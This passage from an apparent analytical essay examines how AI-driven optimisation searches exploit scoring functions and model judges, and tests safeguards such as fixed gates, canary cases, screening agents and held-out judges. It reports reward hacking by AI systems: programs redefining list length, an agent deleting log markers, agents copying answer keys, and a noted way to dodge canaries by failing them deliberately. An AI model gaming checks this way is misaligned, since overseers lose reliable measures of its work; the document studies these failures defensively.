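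A single preference also doesn't show how serious a fault is. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work such as an incorrect diagnosis. The main results count each of these cases as one loss. Selection by win rate would therefore treat ugly slides and a dangerous mistake as equally bad, and might favour a model that fixed the slides because they are easier to fix.

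Expert grading is expensive, so others have begun to replace the experts with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work on GDPval tasks with an expert's. If the AI's work wins or ties, the paper counts the task's full dollar value as produced. As a check, the researchers compared the verdicts of Gemini and two other models, and each pair agreed in 72% to 77% of cases. This doesn't show that the models would agree with an expert, and a shared preference for neat documents would make them agree with each other more often.

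## Trials of safeguards

Harris recommends scoring programs by objective checks instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. But checks can have loopholes too. Many searches already use checks, so we can see which loopholes their candidates exploit and how well attempts to close them work.

### Loopholes in objective checks

AlphaEvolve's users write a function that scores every candidate program, and the search can't alter that function. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used the system for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Programs still often exploited the scoring functions. One user reported a program that created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. This can work because Python, the language of these programs, finds an object's length by running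 the object's own code, so a scoring function that checks the length of a candidate's list accepts whatever number the candidate supplies.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which AI agents modify their own code, had a similar failure. Its evaluation used markers in the agents' logs to detect when they falsely claimed to have used a tool. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers instead of fixing the problem.

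Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to evolve jailbreaks, prompts that get a harmful request past a model's safeguards. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the server. The scoring rule counted a missing response as a success, so these prompts scored well until the researchers began counting missing responses as failures.

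Some exploits are easy to spot. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had language models write programs that pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The score is the sum of the radii, and the best human result is 2.634. Without a safeguard, the highest scores exceeded 10 billion. No valid packing can score above about 2.88, because the circles' combined area can't exceed that of the square. A cut-off there wouldn't reject any valid packing, but it would miss a program that reached 2.7 through an exploit.

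Other exploits produce believable scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatically improving the prompts of AI systems that review contracts and software. In early runs, the agents could read files left over from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases, but only 68.1% without access to any files. A mistake in the answer key revealed the copying, because a perfect score required flagging an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest reviewer would do.

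In another of Wahi's searches, a language model rated software from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first model's instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then produced text that the evaluation program couldn't read, so the program entered a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the original 4s and 5s. The search promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

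Sims's creatures found loopholes through random mutation. In these newer searches, a language model proposes the changes, and it may be able to read the code and figure out how the scoring works. One of Wahi's agents wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would copy the expected answer exactly. Such cases are closer than random mutation to adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent exploits the measure.

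### Gains that don't carry over

A search can also improve its score legitimately but produce results that do poorly on other measures. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a standard design, tried about 2,500 variations and favoured those with the lowest error on validation examples, which included no jailbreaks. The researchers later retrained two of the winning designs on a broader mix of data and tested them on separate examples.

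| Design | Weighted test error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Winner from early in the run | 2.87% | 7.8% | 42.3% |
| Winner from the end of the run | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% |

The search greatly improved detection of attacks in long prompts, which counted towards its score. Detection of jailbreaks got worse, but the overall error does not show this because it averages many kinds of mistake.

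The test results also improved less than the validation scores had suggested. Kramár and colleagues blame noise for part of the gap. Training a probe starts from random numbers, and some starting points suit a particular metric, so a mediocre design can get a good score by luck and serve as a model for later ones. They reduced this effect by training each design from several starting points, which multiplies the computation needed for every evaluation. Repeated training doesn't correct for qualities that the score omits, such as resistance to jailbreaks.

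### The judgement behind a test

People have to decide what counts as success in a test, and their judgement can change the result. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For the same behaviour, the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

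Answer keys also contain judgements, and a mistake in one can mislead a search. In Wahi's system, a program that converted reviewers' comments into an answer key marked some faulty contracts as compliant. An agent lost marks for correctly pointing out that one contract lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

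Fixed rules can also reject good work. Wahi's agents had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule. They passed if the words their quote shared with the reference passage made up at least half of the words in the two combined, counting shared words once. An agent that quoted only the 45 relevant words of a 100-word reference passage would fail, although human reviewers often quote this way.

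Conversely, work can pass every test and still be unacceptable to experts. METR has found that project maintainers would not have merged some AI-written code that passed its tests. Such tests check what a program does with chosen inputs, but maintainers also care whether other people can understand and change it. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study also wanted more than a high score. One couldn't tell whether a result was a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy, and another let an experiment run longer in the hope of a simpler solution.

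A strict test may also give a search too little guidance. One mathematician wanted to cover a set of points with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. The score changed only when a solution saved a whole hyperplane, so it gave the search no sign of whether it was getting closer. The AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit for covering almost all the points. The mathematician warned that, in this kind of problem, a 99% solution can be very different from a complete one. Partial credit might therefore make the problem deceptive in the technical sense, by leading the search towards near misses that can't become solutions.

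### Combining a test with a judge

Tests and judges miss different things, so a designer may want both. In the earlier one-round example, the standard deviation was 1 point for capability and 2 points for appearance, the two were uncorrelated, and the search kept the top 10%. We can add a test that measures capability with an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point.

The judge alone raises capability by 0.78 points a round and the test alone by 1.755/√2 = 1.24. If the designer adds the two scores together, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances of their errors. These are 1 for the test and 4 for the judge, so the best mixture is four parts test to one part judge:

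score = 0.8 × test + 0.2 × judge = C + 0.2A + 0.8 × test error

Its variance is 1 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 1.80, so capability gains 1.755/√1.80 = 1.31 points. The judge contributes little to this gain, and including it does harm whenever it gets more than 40% of the weight. With equal weights, capability gains only 1.17 points.

The best weights also depend on how much appearance varies, which the search itself can change. If mutation produces new ways to impress the judge and the standard deviation of appearance rises to 6, the four-to-one mixture gains only 1.00. Above a standard deviation of 3, the designer would do better to ignore the judge.

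A weighted score lets candidates trade one quality for another. In the four-to-one mixture, 4 extra points of appearance make up for 1 point lost on the test, which is a good trade if appearance is easy to produce. A veto prevents this trade, because a candidate that fails one requirement can't make up for it with high scores on others. The table compares the rules over a single round. In the two veto rules, the first stage rejects half the candidates and the second picks the best fifth of the rest, so the search again keeps 10%.

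| Selection rule | Gain in capability | Gain in appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Test alone | 1.24 | 0 |
| Four parts test to one part judge | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Test has a veto, judge ranks the rest | 1.01 | 2.58 |
| Judge has a veto, test ranks the rest | 1.25 | 0.93 |

A judge's veto seems only slightly better than the mixture at limiting appearance, but its advantage grows if the pass mark stays fixed. Once nearly every candidate passes, better appearance no longer helps a candidate, and selection depends only on the test. Under the mixture, appearance keeps rising as long as candidates differ in it. The same happens if the judge always rejects the worse half, because the pass mark then rises as the population's appearance improves.

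Combining a judge's scores with a test that can disqualify solutions raises capability less than using the test alone. The combination makes sense when the test covers an essential requirement, such as a program running without errors, and only a judge can assess the other requirements. One AlphaEvolve user asked for a rule of this type, which would select the highest-scoring solution among those with no violations.

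These figures apply when the test's error is random. If the error instead comes from an inherited exploit, such as the redefined list, selecting by the test alone increases the exploit by 1.24 points a round, as fast as it increases capability. A judge who can recognise the exploit is then much more valuable.

### Fixed gates that outrank a judge

After the failures described above, Wahi built PROCTOR, which gives fixed rules a veto over a language-model judge. It improves one prompt at a time instead of a population of prompts. One language model diagnoses why the prompt failed, and a second drafts a change. A program then applies the fixed rules, rejecting drafts that make too many edits, add too many examples, tell the target model to read files or run commands, or break the required output format. Drafts that pass go to a third model, the Teacher, which decides whether the change looks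 sound. The program applies approved changes, reruns the evaluation, and keeps each one only if the pass rate doesn't fall.

The Teacher can block a change but can't approve one that has failed a mechanical check. None of the three models can apply changes or read files, so they can't get to the answer keys.

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds and presents each as a bad change that the gates stopped. That overstates their success:

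- Two were drafts with too many examples. The drafting model's own instructions allowed three, but the check allowed only one.
- One was the placeholder prompt, which by Wahi's own account a human audit caught.
- Three were drafts that told the model to use tools, and one was the perfect score that exposed the copied answers.
- Six were changes that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher had approved all six.

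The last group is good evidence that a judge who only reads a proposed change can't tell how it will perform. It also shows that rerunning the evaluation was the most useful gate. But in PROCTOR this gate often depends on a judge too, because a language model decides whether free-form answers and explanations are correct. In one case, the optimiser learned to fill explanations with terms the judge rewarded. A rule that keeps any change with a higher pass rate would have accepted this one, because the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% even though the agent was no better at finding defects.

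Wahi's best evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases comes from 100 contract tasks. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two more passes, and repeating an evaluation could change the number of passes by one. A language model also judged the held-out answers, so they can't show whether the optimiser was exploiting the judge.

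The perfect score that exposed the copying gave Wahi the idea of adding a canary to each set of cases. A canary is a case that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an audit. This requires one extra case per set and can reveal forms of copying that nobody predicted, but an agent could avoid detection by failing the canary on purpose.

The mechanical checks took almost no compute. In the 100-case run, the three models used about 15,000 tokens in total, while the evaluation used about 45 million. There was no comparison run without the gates, so we don't know how much they improved the final prompts. Wahi also lists failures with no mechanical remedy, such as a judge that treated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal 36-month contract term.

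### Six attempts to improve a judge

Before relying on gates, Wahi tried to improve the judge, a language model that rated 54 software directories. After each change to the model's instructions, Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
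| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi attributes the result of round 6 to the order in which a language model writes its score and explanation. If the score comes first, the model then writes reasons to justify it. Putting the explanation first prevents this, whereas a model can fail to follow advice about what to value.

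The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Round 6 produced only three more exact matches than the original instructions, in a single run with one family of models. Experts had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model trained to imitate the experts had scored the other 39. Even the best version disagreed with the reference score in almost half the cases, so a search would still have had many errors to exploit.

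### A second agent that screens parents

Vesper, the system Ishibashi and colleagues used for the circle problem, has a different safeguard. A language-model agent edits a program, and the program gets its score as usual. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Suspect programs can't become parents, however high their scores.

The researchers compared two models with and without screening, and ran each combination twice. In half the runs, the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database. The best scores below exclude results above 3, which are impossible.

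| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs tested, without and with screening | Best score, without and with screening | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 742, 568 | 2.63599, 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452, 338 | 2.63599, 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 90, 87 | 2.63598, 2.61232 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110, 101 | 2.63586, 2.62721 | 0% |

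The stronger model's best score with screening was the same as without it in one comparison and lower in the other. These results don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that screening improved the stronger model's results. Screening also used part of a fixed budget of 40 million tokens, which left that model with about a quarter fewer programs.

Exploits can ruin a search if all the parents come from the top-scoring programs. Vesper chose 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, which may be why legitimate solutions survived without screening. The simple score limit of 3 was enough to find the best of them afterwards. Screening should matter more in problems where nobody knows which scores are impossible.

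The stronger model exploited the scoring more often, which suggests that more capable models need safeguards more, though this is based on only two models and one task. The weaker model did all the screening, so it may have missed subtle exploits, including its own. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report that people checked its verdicts.

A screening agent is another judge, so it removes only the exploits it recognises. Charles Ofria's digital organisms got past his filter with an exploit it did not detect.

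### Looking for loopholes before a run

Closing a loophole before the search starts means the search never breeds from candidates that exploit it. In the AlphaEvolve study, an assistant helped the mathematicians write the scoring function, which they could test on a sample program. A critique agent then looked for known weaknesses, using a list the AlphaEvolve team had built up during development.

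Bäuerle and colleagues consider the critique agent a valuable safety net, but they didn't compare experiments with and without it. It recognised common exploits, but new ones still appeared during the runs. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating.

The mathematicians dealt with this by running short experiments, inspecting the results, correcting the scoring and starting again before they committed to a run of several days. Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend doing a small run first and checking measures that the search doesn't optimise. As Lehman proposed, people notice failures that nobody had thought to forbid, but here they correct the score instead of choosing the parents. This takes expert time for every new problem, and short runs can't reveal exploits that take a long search to discover.

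### Retraining the judge and adding more judges

A designer can add the candidates that fooled a judge to its training. Among the image classifiers, this helped AlexNet but not the digit network. In the simulation, Eicher assumed that the judge would improve.

Someone has to find the exploits and label them correctly, and the judge may learn only those examples. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 directories until it matched the reference scores for 80% of them. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Part of the drop may come from the model-generated scores in the larger set, but the result on the small set was clearly too favourable.

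Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge responds to appearance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two judges' responses have a correlation of 0.5. If m judges score each candidate, the variance of appearance in their average score is

4 × (0.5 + 0.5/m)

The error variance of the average score is 4 with one judge and 2.67 with three, so capability rises by 0.78 points a round with one judge and 0.92 with three. An unlimited number of judges would raise the gain only to 1.01, less than the 1.24 from the single test in the earlier example. If the judges' errors were uncorrelated, the gain with three would be 1.15.

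Each extra judge means evaluating every candidate one more time, and the search can still exploit errors that the judges share, as it did with three image classifiers.

### Held-out judges and early stopping

A held-out judge scores the results but has no influence on which candidates reproduce. Like the second image classifier, it can expose errors specific to the judge used in the search. The method requires few extra judgements if the held-out judge sees only the finalists. The held-out judge stops being independent if the designers keep adjusting the search until it approves, because they are then selecting by its scores. The procedure Kramár and colleagues recommend carries some of this risk, since they investigate whenever the held-out measures lag behind.

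Held-out tasks are more common than held-out judges. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models improve the software that lets another model use tools and carry out tasks. The nine models could see results on 160 tasks, and the researchers scored the final versions on 448 others. All nine improved on the starting software, and the best raised the software's held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3, so the gains extended beyond the tasks the models had practised on.

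Every task collection in Evo-Bench relies at least partly on a language model for scoring and uses the same scoring methods for practice and held-out tasks. The held-out tasks show whether a model has memorised answers, but a style that the scorer favours would raise scores on both sets. Ruling this out would require a different scorer or a measurement of real outcomes.

Early stopping ends the search before it has fully exploited the judge. Huang and colleagues found that models often discovered good designs quickly and then made harmful changes in later rounds. However, the designer can't tell from the judge's scores when to stop. Stopping too early also prevents later improvements, such as the capable programs that eventually replace the weak deceivers in the example based on Harris's model.

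PROCTOR gives a warning when the pass rate rises on the cases used for optimisation but not on the held-out ones. This warning works poorly with small sets. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. To measure a pass rate of about 70% to within 5 points, a designer would need about 320 cases. At the rate Wahi recorded, each evaluation of that many cases would use roughly 144 million tokens.

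### Help for human raters

Designers can help human raters instead of replacing them. A critique model points out possible faults in a candidate. In a debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and the rater decides which side is right. Both methods assume that checking a specific claim is easier than finding a fault unaided.

Wahi cites experiments that support debate, but warns that it can make judges more confident without making them more accurate. He proposes a version with four roles for language models. The first lists the facts about a piece of software without judging it, the second argues for a high score, the third looks for serious faults and the fourth decides. A confirmed fault such as a serious memory leak would cap the robustness score at 2 out of 5, however good the argument for a high score. The design requires four model calls per judgement instead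 of one, and Wahi has not tested it.

Debate may also lead an ordinary rater to side with the better arguer instead of the better evidence, since even elite human debaters lost to AI in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A critic based on the same model as the candidate may overlook the same faults. Score limits like those Wahi proposes would protect only against faults that someone has listed in advance and that the deciding model can confirm.

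Some forms of help let raters inspect the result themselves. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve worked with programs of more than 1,000 lines, which many of them could not easily read. They relied mainly on what the programs had constructed, such as a set of points, and on pictures of it. AI-written summaries described each program's strategy only vaguely, but helped the mathematicians decide which programs to examine. A picture of a geometric construction can reveal a cheat to someone who knows the problem. It is less useful when the fault lies in something the picture doesn't show, and someone still has to write and check the code that draws it.
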